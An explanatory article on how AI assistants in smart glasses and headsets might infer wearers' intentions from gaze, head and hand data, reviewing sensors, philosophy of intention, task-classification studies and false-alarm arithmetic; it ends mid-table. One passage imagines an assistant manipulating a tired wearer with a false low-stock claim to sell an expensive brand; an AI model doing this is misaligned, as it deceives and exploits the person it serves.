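# Risks of AI assistants that infer users' intentions from egocentric sensing

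## How glasses and headsets sense their wearer

Egocentric sensing means recording from a person's own viewpoint, with cameras and other sensors worn on the head or wrist. Smart glasses and virtual-reality headsets both do this. Since about 2023, their makers have connected these sensors to AI assistants so that wearers can ask about whatever is in view. The same recordings also let an assistant guess what the wearer wants done without being told, which is known as goal inference. A proactive assistant offers help or acts before anyone asks. The worry is that software that can track a person's eyes, head and hands through the day has unusually good data for predicting what that person will do next, and perhaps for changing it.

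A wearer in a kitchen lifts a coffee jar from the shelf, finds it empty and stares at it for a second or two. The wearer has said nothing, but a voice from the glasses asks whether to add coffee to the shopping list. To ask this, the system had to detect the jar, recognize that it was empty, and determine that the wearer was looking at it rather than at the kettle behind it. Sensors can supply most of what the system needed, but not the assumption that people who stare at an empty jar tend to want more of what was in it.

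### The sensors and what they miss

Glasses and headsets get most of their information from the outward camera. In a survey of the field, *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most commercial glasses carry an ultra-wide camera of 12 to 16 megapixels, enough to recognise objects and follow an activity. In the kitchen, its video frames contain the jar, but also the hand, the shelf, the kettle and perhaps thirty other things, and nothing in the picture shows which one matters to the wearer. Software can assume that it is near the middle of the frame, which is a fair guess when the wearer holds a jar up to their face but not when they glance sideways at a shelf.

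Eye cameras sit on the inside of the frame and film the eyes, usually under infrared light, which the wearer cannot see. Software locates the pupil and the reflections of the infrared lamps on the surface of the eye, then computes where the eye is pointing from their relative positions. Most systems first need a short calibration, in which the wearer looks at a series of dots in known places. The software then produces dozens or more gaze directions each second.

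Software then sorts that stream into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a period, typically a few tenths of a second, in which the eyes rest on one spot. A saccade is a fast jump between spots that takes a few hundredths of a second, during which a person takes in very little. A common rule counts any movement faster than roughly 30 degrees per second as a saccade and everything else as a fixation. The rule needs a correction on a head-worn device, because someone who turns their head while looking at the jar has to turn their eyes the other way to stay on it. The tracker then records a moving eye although the gaze never left the jar.

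The same cameras detect blinks and measure pupil size. Psychologists are interested in pupil size because pupils widen a little with mental effort and excitement. But pupils respond far more strongly to light, and the light from an open fridge is enough to mask the effect.

An eye tracker measures only the direction of the wearer's gaze. To identify what the wearer is looking at, the software has to map the gaze point onto the outward camera's image. An error of one degree is about a centimetre at arm's length but five centimetres at three metres, which is enough to confuse the coffee with the tea on a crowded shelf. Glasses also slip down the nose, which spoils the calibration. Even an accurate gaze point can mislead, because a person can look at a jar while thinking about something else.

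An inertial measurement unit tracks the head by measuring acceleration along three axes and rotation about three (hence "six-axis" in product sheets). Its readings show whether the wearer is walking, nodding, turning or standing still, and provide the correction the eye tracker needs. Yuan and colleagues note that designers use them to steady the video, to detect head gestures, and as cues to behaviour and attention. The chip cannot register a glance made with the eyes alone. It also gives a poor estimate of where in a room the wearer stands, because small errors add up within seconds, so devices that need a position combine the chip's readings with camera images and sometimes with depth sensors.

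Hand tracking usually relies on cameras. Software finds the finger joints in each image and estimates their positions in three dimensions, which lets it recognize a reach, a grip or a pinch. It loses track of the hand when the hand leaves the cameras' view or is hidden behind an object. A wristband avoids this problem by using electrodes against the skin to detect the electrical activity of the muscles that move the fingers, a technique called surface electromyography (sEMG). Meta includes such a band with its Ray-Ban Display glasses, and wearers control the small screen with finger gestures that the band detects (UploadVR, 2025). In principle, this works even with a hand in a pocket. However, the muscle signal does not reveal what the hand is holding, and a band on one wrist can't track the other hand.

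### From signals to a suggestion

Glasses don't have enough battery capacity to run all of this all day. The twelve products compared by Yuan and colleagues have batteries of 160 to 660 milliampere-hours, while a phone has several thousand. Some makers therefore use two chips. A very low-power chip detects the wake word and monitors motion readings, while the main processor stays in sleep mode until it is needed. The glasses handle light processing themselves and send heavy reasoning to a data centre, because no chip that fits in the frame can yet run the large models.

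Power limits proactive help however capable the model is, because an assistant cannot react to the empty jar while the camera is off. Meta (2025) announced that its assistant would be always available instead of waiting for a wake phrase, but conceded that all-day operation was still a technical challenge. At the time, a session of "live AI", in which the assistant follows the scene continuously, lasted an hour or two. The camera may also be off by design. Android Developers' *AI in your app*, Google's guide for developers of AI glasses software, advises requiring an explicit trigger, such as a gesture, before any sensor starts, and having the assistant ask before it turns on the camera. An app that followed this advice would need the wearer's permission before it could see the jar.

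When the camera is on, its frames go, often through the wearer's phone, to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The software keeps only some of the frames, often about one per second, and cuts each into small patches. An encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers, which enters the model with the words of the prompt. A fixation that lasts a quarter of a second can easily fall between two frames, and even a frame taken during the fixation does not show where the eyes were pointed.

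When a device has gaze data, the developer must put it into a form the model can use. One option is to draw a dot or circle on the frame at the point of gaze, or to crop the picture around it. Another is to turn the signals into a line of text, such as "looked at coffee jar for 1.8 seconds, holding it in left hand, standing still". Text takes little compute to process and can cover several minutes, but it depends on an earlier program recognising the jar correctly, and the model cannot detect a mistake unless it also receives the picture. A dot keeps the picture but loses most of the timing. Without an eye tracker, the model receives plain frames and has to infer the object of interest from the hands and the middle of the view.

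Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, another survey of smart glasses, compress the whole arrangement into one function. With the time indices left out, it reads:

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

Here *o* is the recent stream of observations: first-person video, sound, motion and location, gaze and hands, button presses, and the device's own state and permissions. The system's stored memory, *s*, might include the date of the last coffee purchase. *B* is the budget of weight, power, heat and network connection. On the left, *y* is the feedback to the wearer, *s′* is the updated memory, and *α* is an optional action. In the kitchen example, *y* is the spoken question, *α* adds a line to the shopping list once the wearer agrees, and *s′* records that the wearer agreed.

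The remaining variable, *q*, is the wearer's intent, which Zhang and colleagues define as "explicit or inferred". Both kinds are represented by the same variable, so the rest of the system can act on a guess just as it would on a spoken request. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on how often the guess is right.

### Three uses for a guess

It also depends on what the system is trying to achieve. Zhang and colleagues define the aim as maximising an expected utility *U*, subject to limits on delay, energy, heat, privacy risk and social disruption. By utility they mean success at real-world tasks, presumably the wearer's. But the mathematics would work just as well if *U* measured a retailer's sales, and none of the five limits restricts how far the system may influence the wearer.

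The assistant can therefore use the same guess about the jar in three ways. It can help, by adding coffee to the list when the wearer wants it there. It can nudge, which means changing how choices are presented in a way that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives much. For example, it could show the list with one brand already ticked and the others a tap away. It can also manipulate. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but the core is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, often without the person noticing. On most accounts, an assistant would be manipulating the wearer if it waited until they seemed tired to offer an expensive brand, then falsely said that stocks were running low. All three examples are invented, and they involve identical sensors.

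### What the products of late 2026 can record

Most smart glasses on the market record the wearer's surroundings but don't track the wearer's eyes. The specification table in Yuan and colleagues' survey, which covers products launched between September 2023 and June 2026, has columns for camera, motion, spatial awareness and microphones but none for eye tracking. Meta's current range fits this pattern, except for an audio model that has no camera. Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses will weigh less than a stick of butter*, lists that model at $349, the third generation of the Ray-Ban Meta camera glasses at $449 and the Ray-Ban Display at $799.

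Google and Samsung have only just entered the smart-glasses market. Orders opened on 12 November for their glasses, which have frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, a 12-megapixel camera and Google's Gemini assistant, but no display (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). The camera and microphones feed Gemini through a connected Galaxy phone, and the answer plays through the speakers (Rojas, 2026, *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses*). Apple sells no such glasses, and on 12 November *Supplier claims it's been working on "Apple's AI glasses"* (O'Boyle, 2026) still described them only as a rumour.

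Snap's SPECS are full augmented-reality glasses, which place digital objects in the wearer's view of the room. The first orders began shipping on 5 December, according to GadgetBond's *Snap begins shipping $2,195 SPECS AR glasses* (2026). The glasses have colour and infrared cameras and six-axis motion sensors, according to iThinkDifferent's *SPECS augmented reality glasses bring Snap into full AR computing*, and they track the hands. They do not track the eyes, an omission that the analyst Anshel Sag regretted in Moor Insights & Strategy's *Snap SPECS* (2026). Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) nevertheless promises AI that can "understand what you're trying to accomplish". Goal inference does not strictly require gaze, but without it the AI would have to rely on the scene, the hands and the voice.

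Apple's Vision Pro and Samsung's Galaxy XR headsets both have inward-facing cameras that track the eyes, because the wearer selects a button by looking at it and pinching two fingers together. Each maker's rules determine whether apps may read the gaze data itself. Meta's Quest 3 has no eye tracking, but the company's VR Glasses, due in spring 2027, will have it. In *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On*, Pero (2026) reports calibrating a pair by looking at dots and pinching them, and finding the controls very similar to the Vision Pro's.

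| Device | Status, early December 2026 | Outward camera | Eye tracking | Hands or wrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | On sale | Yes | None known | None known |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | On sale in the US | Yes | No | sEMG wristband |
| Google/Samsung glasses | On order, delivery due over the holidays | Yes | None known | None known |
| Snap SPECS | First orders shipping | Yes | No | Camera tracking |
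| Meta Quest 3 | Sold since 2023 | Yes | No | Camera tracking |
| Apple Vision Pro | Sold since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Camera tracking |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Sold since 2025 | Yes | Yes | Camera tracking |
| Meta VR Glasses | Due spring 2027 | Yes | Yes | Camera tracking |
| Meta Aria Gen 2 | Research use only | Yes | Yes | Camera tracking |

Aria, in the last row, is a line of glasses that Meta builds for researchers. It matters even though it has no sales. The glasses record video, sound, eye movements and head motion on a common clock, and they are light enough to wear on ordinary errands. The second generation also measures blinks and pupil diameter. A scientist can use Aria recordings, but not the output of Ray-Ban Metas, to line up the moment the eyes reached a jar with the moment the hand did.

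Results from one kind of device should therefore be applied to another with care. Zhang and colleagues do not count findings from immersive headsets as direct evidence of what lightweight glasses can do. Gaze studies on research hardware call for the same caution, because they show what an assistant could infer from good eye data, which the camera glasses now on sale do not provide. This gap between devices may not last. Meta's VR Glasses weigh about 100 grams, with the processor and battery in a pocket-sized puck, compared with 515 grams for the Quest 3, and they add the eye tracking that the Quest 3 lacks.

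## Attention, intention and mental state as different things to infer

An assistant that offers to buy coffee because the wearer is staring at an empty jar is making several guesses. The first is about attention, that the wearer is thinking about the jar and not just looking at it. The second is about preference, that they like coffee better than the alternatives. The offer also assumes an intention to get coffee, which is a separate guess because people can like coffee without planning to get any. A mental state such as confusion or fatigue is a condition the person is in, and it need not mean that the person plans to do anything. A confused reader may want an explanation, or may want quiet to work it out.

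Researchers don't use these terms uniformly. *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021) uses "mental state" to cover goals as well as mood and distraction, which makes an intention one kind of mental state. Intentions are still worth distinguishing from confusion or fatigue because they call for different evidence and different help.

Even inferring preference from attention is unreliable. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) compares two people who looked at the same painting for the same purpose. One spent 8.3 seconds on the central figure, 5.4 on the other people and 4.3 on the background. The other spent 2.2, 1.4 and 1.0 seconds. The first viewer was slower, but both divided their time almost identically, with 46% and 48% of it going to the central figure. Judging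 interest by raw times would make the first viewer seem about four times as interested in everything.

### From the plan to the grip

Intention is the hardest of these to define. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argued that an intention is more than a desire joined to a belief about how to satisfy it. People settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive, and then arrange their later choices around the plan. They can only do this if their intentions are compatible. Someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. A wearer can likewise want a cup of coffee and intend not to have one.

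Bratman distinguished intending to start the car later from intending to start it now. *The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) expanded this kind of two-part scheme to three levels. A distal intention is a plan that someone has adopted but can hold apart from the present situation, such as cutting down on coffee this month. A proximal intention ties an action to the present situation, such as making tea now with this kettle. A motor intention sets the details of the movement, such as the shape of the grip, and people are mostly unaware of it. The two higher levels remain active during the movement. The distal intention governs whether the action serves the person's reasons, while the proximal intention guides it through the situation as the person perceives it.

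"About to grasp the cup" describes an intention at the motor level and perhaps the proximal level. "Wants to cut down on coffee" describes a distal intention, or only a wish if the wearer hasn't settled on it. Both can be true of the wearer at the same time.

Movement can reveal some intentions. As Pacherie points out, people grasp a cup one way to drink from it and another way to turn it upside down, because the motor system plans the grip around the next use. A hand tracker might therefore distinguish drinking from washing up before either has started. But the grip won't show whether this is the day's first coffee or fifth, and a two-second recording of eyes and hands won't reveal the wearer's plans for the month. What the wearer has said, or has done over several weeks, would be better evidence of those plans.

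Pacherie allows that a routine act can begin from a motor intention alone, with no higher intention behind it, when seeing an object sets off a well-practised movement. For example, a wearer who has decided to give up coffee may still reach for a cup out of habit, and a system that correctly predicts the reach has predicted an action the wearer had decided against.

An experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti, which Pacherie describes, produced a similar split. Participants pointed at a green target, with instructions to follow it if it jumped but to stop if it changed colour. When the target did both, in a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds they corrected course towards its new position instead of stopping.

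The philosopher Brozzo objected that motor intentions are not genuine intentions. Genuine intentions, he argued, are open to consciousness, connect with a person's other attitudes and have to be consistent with one another, and motor intentions meet none of these conditions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, concede that their usage departs from tradition, but reply that the higher levels of intention constrain and correct the motor level, so it is normally consistent with the rest. This reply seems weakest for habits, where no proximal intention constrained the movement.

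This disagreement is partly about what the word "intention" means, but it affects how to read claims about products. In *AI-mediated gaze-based intention recognition for smart eyewear*, Newn, Tag and colleagues (2019) proposed glasses that would "discreetly identify the user's intentions through gaze". If motor intentions count, a system could meet that description by predicting a reach half a second ahead, but if only plans count, it would have to infer those, which is much harder.

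### When gaze and intention come apart

When a wearer stares at a coffee jar while thinking about a phone call, an assistant has no basis for guessing a preference or intention from that gaze, because the wearer isn't paying attention to the jar.

A wearer who is trying to drink less coffee may look at the jar because it is tempting, or in order to push it to the back of the shelf. The wearer is paying attention to the coffee and may want it, but intends not to drink it. Software that assumes people want whatever they look at for a long time would offer coffee to someone who had decided against it. People also look closely at hazards such as broken glass, mostly to avoid them.

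Looking at a price out of curiosity is a subtler case, because the wearer does have an intention, which is to find out the price. They may be amazed at how much the beans cost. For a second or so, their gaze could be identical to that of a shopper about to buy. The assistant would have to ask, or wait to see whether they reach for the bag.

One of Bratman's examples suggests that even a complete record of what a wearer is trying to do could leave their intentions unclear. A player steers two video-game missiles at two targets, one with each hand. The player knows that the machines will shut down if both missiles are about to hit, but aims at both targets to improve the odds of hitting one. One missile hits. Bratman argues that the player hit that target intentionally without having intended to hit it in particular. The player was trying equally hard to hit the other target, so intending to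 hit one would mean also intending to hit the other, and the player knew that both could not succeed. Other philosophers, including John Searle, hold that anyone who does something intentionally also intends to do it.

### Reasoning backwards from gaze

These cases are hard because one gaze pattern can have many causes. Confusion makes readers go back over a sentence, but a reader who goes back isn't necessarily confused. Inferring one possible cause from an effect is called reverse inference. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) lists confusion, verification, curiosity, familiarity and planning as possible causes of the same visual behaviour, and treats gaze as probabilistic evidence.

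Danry and colleagues also ran into this problem with their own assistant, which used Meta's Aria research glasses and a language model to find where people had struggled with a text. Many participants thought it did this well, but one complained that it had flagged rereading as struggle when "those were the parts I understood the best". Another had skimmed a passage because the topic was familiar, and the system interpreted this as a need for more help. A third was comparing two terms to see how they were connected, but the assistant inferred that the reader wanted a definition of each. Danry and colleagues suspect that their prompt encouraged such errors, since it told the model to look for needs.

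The best-known case of reverse inference from gaze comes from the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus, who in the 1960s recorded a viewer's eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting *An Unexpected Visitor*. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* reports that the viewer looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when asked how wealthy the family was, and at the people's faces when asked how old they were. Yarbus's data came from one person and showed that a task can change where someone looks. Many researchers took them to imply the reverse as well, that eye movements reveal the task.

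In 2012 Greene, Liu and Wolfe tried to infer viewers' tasks from their eye movements and reported that they failed. Participants looked at black-and-white photographs from the Time Life archive for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks: memorising the picture, working out its decade, judging the people's wealth or judging their social context. Coco and Keller (2014), in *Classification of Visual and Linguistic Tasks using Eye-movement Features*, explain that the team reduced each trial to seven numbers, including the number of fixations, their average length, and the shares of time spent on faces, bodies and objects. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, identified the task correctly from these numbers 25.9% of the time, when chance was 25%. Human judges who saw the eye movements drawn over the photographs did no better than chance either.

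Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, analysed the same recordings with a classifier that combines many weak rules, and reached 34.12% accuracy. Guessing would do that well about once in 10,000 attempts. They then repeated Yarbus's experiment with 21 observers, 15 scenes and all seven of his questions, and got 24.21% against a chance level of 14.29%. Kanan and colleagues got higher accuracy from the 2012 recordings in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, and Haji-Abolhassani and Clark got the highest, with a model that tracks how fixations follow one another. Cole and colleagues list most of the results below, and the last row is their own.

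| Study | Recordings | Tasks | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, Liu and Wolfe | Their own | 4 | 25.9% | 25% |
| Borji and Itti | Greene's | 4 | 34.1% | 25% |
| Kanan and colleagues | Greene's | 4 | 37.9% | 25% |
| Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | Greene's | 4 | 59.6% | 25% |
| Borji and Itti | Their own | 7 | 24.2% | 14.3% |
| Coco and Keller | Their own | 3 | 84% | 33% |
| Cole and colleagues | Their own | 3 | 53–54% | 33% |

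So the 2012 recordings did contain information about the task, as Yarbus's defenders argued, but the original analysis missed it. In a larger replication, Fačevicová and colleagues showed Repin's painting to 144 people under seven tasks, and could also infer the task at above chance level from how viewers divided their time. But above-chance accuracy can still be low. Borji and Itti's classifier was wrong on about two in three trials in the 2012 data, even though it only had to choose among four tasks that the experimenters had picked. Glasses worn in a kitchen have no such list of what the wearer might be doing.

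Results also depend on how different the tasks are. Coco and Keller suspected that Greene's tasks all required similar kinds of looking, so they compared counting objects in a scene, naming objects aloud and describing a scene aloud. Their 84% accuracy is the highest in the table, but a different group of people did each task, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the groups. When Cole and colleagues tried the method on their own recordings, it did not beat chance.

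Cole and colleagues' neural network used raw eye positions and pupil size to classify whether people were searching a picture for a letter, memorising it or rating how pleasant it was. The team pooled all participants' trials and split them at random, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data. A cross-user test would have included only people whose data the network had never trained on. This matters because gaze habits differ a lot from person to person. In a roadside experiment, *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, a classifier identified the right observer 31% of the time against a baseline of 9%, but it could tell which of two judgements people were making for only two of the 14 participants. Glasses that had learned from their owner for a month might do better than a new pair.

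People can sometimes infer a viewer's task from eye movements too. Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017), in *Human classifier*, showed eye movements to 110 students, who had to say whether the viewer had been searching, memorising or rating. With fixations drawn on a black background, the students recognised searching 62% of the time, against a chance level of 33%. With the original scene behind the fixations, they recognised it 45% of the time. All the examples of searching came from one viewer, though, so the result may partly reflect that person's habits.

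Most of these experiments used still pictures on a screen, which are a poor substitute for physical tasks in a real kitchen. Coco and Keller note that people who are pouring tea look at the spout of the kettle. The object in a person's hands also narrows down the task, and experiments with pictures lack that cue. The figures in the table may therefore understate what glasses could infer about physical activity. They provide little evidence about inferring distal plans, because the experimenters supplied the goals.

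### Rare needs and false alarms

Experiments like these usually give each task about the same number of trials. Real needs are not so evenly spread, and a detector that works well in a balanced test can be mostly wrong in daily use. What matters is the base rate, meaning how common the need is before anyone looks at the sensor data. Bayes' theorem shows how it enters:

P(need | alert) = P(alert | need) × P(need) / [P(alert | need) × P(need) + P(alert | no need) × P(no need)]

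The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the chance that the wearer wants help, given that the detector has gone off.

In a hypothetical example, a wearer wants help at 2% of moments, and the detector goes off at 90% of those moments and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, the wearer wants help at 20, and the detector catches 18 of them. It also goes off by mistake at 98 of the remaining 980, so 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 15.5%, are right. If the assistant offered help at every alert, more than five in six of its offers would be unwelcome.

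The same detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 moments correctly, so its maker could advertise it as 90% accurate, although a detector that never went off would be 98% accurate. In a laboratory test where people needed help half the time, 90% of its alerts would be right. In daily use, catching all 20 real needs would raise the share of correct alerts only from 15.5% to 16.9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 65%.

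Context can improve an assistant's inferences as much as better hardware can. The original detector is right in 79% of its alerts when the wearer is assembling unfamiliar furniture and wants help at 30% of moments, but in only about 4% when the wearer is making their usual breakfast and wants help at 0.5% of moments. An assistant that recognises the activity can therefore judge much better whether the same stare means the wearer wants help.

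But context can also change the detector's error rates, so rates measured at a desk can't be assumed to hold in a supermarket. Shoppers look at many things out of curiosity, and the false alarm rate there might be 40% instead of 10%. If the base rate were again 2%, only about 4% of alerts would be right.

Waiting for a second alert would raise the chance that the wearer wanted help from 15.5% to about 62% if errors in the two alerts were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. A reader who rereads the parts they understand best will do it again on the next page and trigger another false alert for the same reason.

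## Predicting the next action from eyes, head and hands

Predicting which object a wearer will pick up in the next second is much easier than working out why they want it. People use sight to guide a hand to an object, so in practised tasks the eyes usually get there first. *In what ways do eye movements contribute to everyday activities?* (Land and Hayhoe, 2001) compared two studies of people preparing food and found that the eyes usually reached the next object before any sign that the hands were about to handle it.

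People tend to look at objects shortly before acting on them. In *The roles of vision and eye movements*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) recorded the eye movements of three people making tea. Each step, such as lifting the kettle, typically involved four to six fixations on the relevant objects, and vision led action by a second or less. The lead is typically half a second in many everyday tasks, though people look further ahead when making tea than when making a sandwich.

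Whether gaze leads the hand also depends on practice. In Flanagan Lab recordings of people learning to control a cursor, beginners' eyes followed it around the screen. They looked straight at each target, ahead of the hand, only after considerable practice. If the same holds for cooking or assembling furniture, gaze will predict actions best when the wearer knows the task well and needs the least help.

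Head movement is a later and coarser cue than eye movement. In a large shift of gaze the eyes usually start slightly before the head, and a head turned towards a shelf doesn't show which jar the eyes have settled on. But smart glasses commonly have a motion sensor, while few track the eyes. *The coordination of eye, head, and hand movements in a natural task* reports a block-copying experiment in which participants moved their eyes, heads and hands in a fixed order, although the pattern changed with the immediate context. Software could therefore treat a head turn as a hint that a reach is coming, even without eye data.

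### From gaze to a probability for each object

Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015), in *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, built a predictor simple enough to follow step by step. Thirteen pairs of people wearing eye-tracking glasses sat at a table with 23 toy sandwich ingredients. One person in each pair, the customer, asked aloud for 15 ingredients, one at a time, and the other added each to the sandwich. They then swapped roles. The team discarded requests with too much missing gaze data, which left 276. For each remaining request, the software had to predict the ingredient from the customer's gaze before the customer named it.

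The glasses took 30 gaze readings a second. Software grouped these into fixations and labelled each with its target, such as an ingredient, the bread or the other person. For every ingredient the customer had looked at, the predictor then calculated four features. Suppose a customer looks at the ham for 0.3 seconds, the cheddar for 0.5 and the ham again for 0.9:

| Feature | Ham | Cheddar |
|---|---|---|
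| Number of glances | 2 | 1 |
| Length of first glance | 300 ms | 500 ms |
| Total length of all glances | 1,200 ms | 500 ms |
| Most recently looked at | Yes | No |

A classifier called a support vector machine gives each ingredient a score. The type that Huang and colleagues used has this standard form:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here *x* is the ingredient's list of four features and each *xᵢ* is a list from the training data. The label *yᵢ* is +1 if the customer then requested the ingredient described by *xᵢ* and −1 if not. Training sets the weights *αᵢ* and the offset *b*, while *γ* controls how quickly an example's influence fades as it becomes less similar to *x*. The ham gets a high score if the customer's glances at it resemble those that came before past requests. A fitted curve converts each score into a probability. The software updates the probabilities after every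 fixation and predicts the ingredient with the highest one.

This method picked the right ingredient 76.4% of the time, compared with 4% to 11% for random guessing, depending on how many ingredients remained. Just choosing the last ingredient the customer looked at was right 65.2% of the time, so most of the improvement over chance came from knowing where the customer looked just before the request. Total looking time was the most informative of the four features.

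Huang and colleagues also report that correct predictions came about 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke. They measured this in hindsight, from the last time the prediction changed to the start of the request. Over that period, the average probability of the predicted ingredient rose from 0.36 to 0.75. The 76.4% describes predictions at the moment of speech, and an assistant that acted 1.8 seconds earlier could not have distinguished the predictions that would last from those that would change.

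A more cautious version made a prediction only when an ingredient's probability passed 0.5. It made no prediction in 29% of cases and was right in 86% of the rest, about 1.4 seconds in advance. An assistant could make the same trade-off to reduce unwanted offers. But every case in the experiment ended in a request, so the experiment didn't test whether the software could tell if the customer wanted anything at all. In daily life, false alarms would come from mistakes about that.

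Huang and colleagues examined 62 wrong predictions. In 23, the tracker recorded no glance at the requested ingredient, perhaps because the customer had chosen it during an earlier round or because the tracker missed the glance. In others, the customer divided their attention between two or more ingredients, or looked longer at one they didn't ask for. The team tested the predictor on requests it hadn't trained on, but apparently allowed the same person's requests to appear in both the training and test data, so the predictor may be less accurate for new people.

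Customers who hadn't settled on an ingredient tended to look around the table and keep returning to the one they eventually requested. In those cases the software may have been tracking a choice as the customer made it. The team suggested that an online shop could recommend products based on gaze, which would mean intervening before the customer had decided.

### Detecting that a selection is coming

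David-John and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Gaze-Based Prediction of the Intent to Interact in Virtual Reality*, tried to predict when fifteen participants would select items in virtual reality. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The most useful features were gaze speed, the properties of saccades, and whether the eyes were scanning broadly or concentrating on details. A system could calculate all of these without identifying any objects.

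The team reported that it could predict the onset of a selection. But *GazeIntent* (Narkar, Michalak and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that David-John co-wrote, gives the model's score as only 0.12 and notes that the model never ran in real time. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of predicted selections that are correct, and recall is the share of actual selections that the model predicts. The chance level equals the share of moments that lead to a selection. If that share were 2%, a score of 0.12 would be six times the chance level, but most of the predicted selections would still be wrong.

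David-John's study came out of Facebook, now Meta, which also applied for a patent on the idea. *Facebook's Systems and methods for signaling the onset of a user’s intent (2022)* describes software that would use gaze to detect when a person is about to interact with the system, and only then look for objects and target one on the person's behalf. In some versions, the system would not need to know where the person was looking, which would save computing power. A patent application doesn't show that the method works or that Meta uses it.

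Later models scored far higher in narrower tests. Narkar and colleagues asked 18 people to find which of three numbers was divisible by a given number and select it with a hand controller. Their model reached an F1 of 0.94, where F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Stretches of gaze data that didn't lead to a selection outnumbered those that did by nine to one, so a detector that always predicted a selection would have had an F1 of about 0.18. However, the model had trained on earlier data from the same people doing the same task. *Gaze-Based Interaction Intention Recognition in Virtual Reality (2022)* reports an almost identical F1 of 0.943 from ten people who selected spheres or teleported around an empty virtual room. The study counted only the last 0.4 or 0.8 seconds before a click as showing an intention. By then participants were probably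 already aiming the controller, so the model may partly have detected an action that had begun.

The two papers also disagree about what the 2021 study found. Narkar and colleagues say the most useful features differed between users, which would favour training a model for each wearer, while the 2022 paper says they were very similar across users. In Narkar's own experiment, 63% preferred a personalised model to a general one.

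### One second ahead in a furnished room

In *Seeing My Future*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used data on people's eyes, head and hands to predict one second of behaviour from the second before it. The data came from recordings of people wearing Meta's Aria research glasses during everyday activities in two furnished rooms. The software received gaze direction, head position and direction, the positions of both hands, and the names and locations of 48 objects. It first estimated how likely the person was to handle each object and kept the 12 most likely. It then predicted how the eyes, head, hands and objects would move.

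On the whole test set, the software achieved an average precision of 98.6 out of 100 for predicting which objects people would be handling. Most of these predictions are easy, because someone holding a jar will usually still be holding it a second later. When Xu and colleagues kept only clips in which the person started or stopped handling something, the score fell to 70.5. The best competing method's score fell from 68.7 to 35.6. The lower scores are more relevant to an assistant meant to act before the wearer does.

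Predicted gaze was off by 14 degrees on average over the coming second, or about 15 centimetres at arm's length. Predicted head direction was off by only 8 degrees, presumably because heads move more slowly than eyes. The software could still identify objects fairly well because it had data on what was in the room and where. Glasses in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to infer that from video. The test set had only ten recordings, and the recordings were split at random rather than by user, so the results don't establish how well the software works for new users.

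### Gaze as a command and gaze as a leak

In the experiments so far, people mostly moved their eyes to do a task, and software inferred something from the movements. A wearer who looks at a jar during a task reveals information without intending to tell the assistant anything. Wearers can also use their eyes to give commands, such as by looking at a button to select it. An eye tracker records both kinds of gaze in the same way.

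Systems that respond to gaze easily mistake looking at something for intending to act on it. If a glance is enough to press a button, people will press buttons they only meant to read, which designers call the Midas touch problem. The usual remedy is a dwell time, a set period for which the wearer must keep looking. *Look and Talk* (Zhang and Rekimoto, 2025) proposed waking an AI assistant by looking for two seconds at its avatar, which sits above the normal line of sight, where few people would stare by accident. Only two people tried it, with an experimenter secretly activating the assistant by hand, and both found two seconds slightly too long.

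Narkar and colleagues' GazeIntent system shortens or lengthens the dwell time according to the estimated probability that the wearer intends to make a selection. The wearer still gives a command by looking, but how long they have to look depends on information they reveal unintentionally. This makes the interface faster but harder for the wearer to predict.

Users can state a command aloud while the system uses their gaze to fill in the details. In Lai, Yuan and colleagues' *FAM-HRI* (2025), a person wearing Aria glasses tells a robot to put "the apple there on the table". A language model identifies which words refer to an object or place, and the system checks where the person was looking as they spoke those words. It has to match gaze to specific words because people look at the target only at certain points in the sentence.

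*SIAgent* (Wang, Gu and Lu, 2026) reports recognising 97.2% of intents in virtual reality, against 93.1% for the gaze-and-pinch control common in headsets. An "intent" here is a command that the participant acts out on purpose. To pour water, for example, a participant looks at a virtual bottle and mimes pouring. The system records eye and hand movements for three seconds, then a language model describes them in words and lists up to six possible commands. The participant picks the right one.

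The 97.2% therefore includes help from the person whose intent the system was recognising. In a smaller test with three participants, the first command on the list was right 83.3% of the time. The main comparison had 16 participants, who each did 18 tasks with each method, so the difference between 97.2% and 93.1% is 12 of 288 trials. Handheld controllers also reached 97.2%. These experiments used language models from 2024, and current ones might well do better. They might also respond faster. In the experiments, the language model took an average of 9.1 seconds to respond, and this delay caused some tasks to time out.

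Wang and colleagues then tested what the hands contributed. Three participants acted out 21 ambiguous tasks, such as opening, closing, switching on or switching off the same laptop:

| Data given to the language model | First guess right | Right answer in top three | Right answer in top six |
|---|---|---|---|
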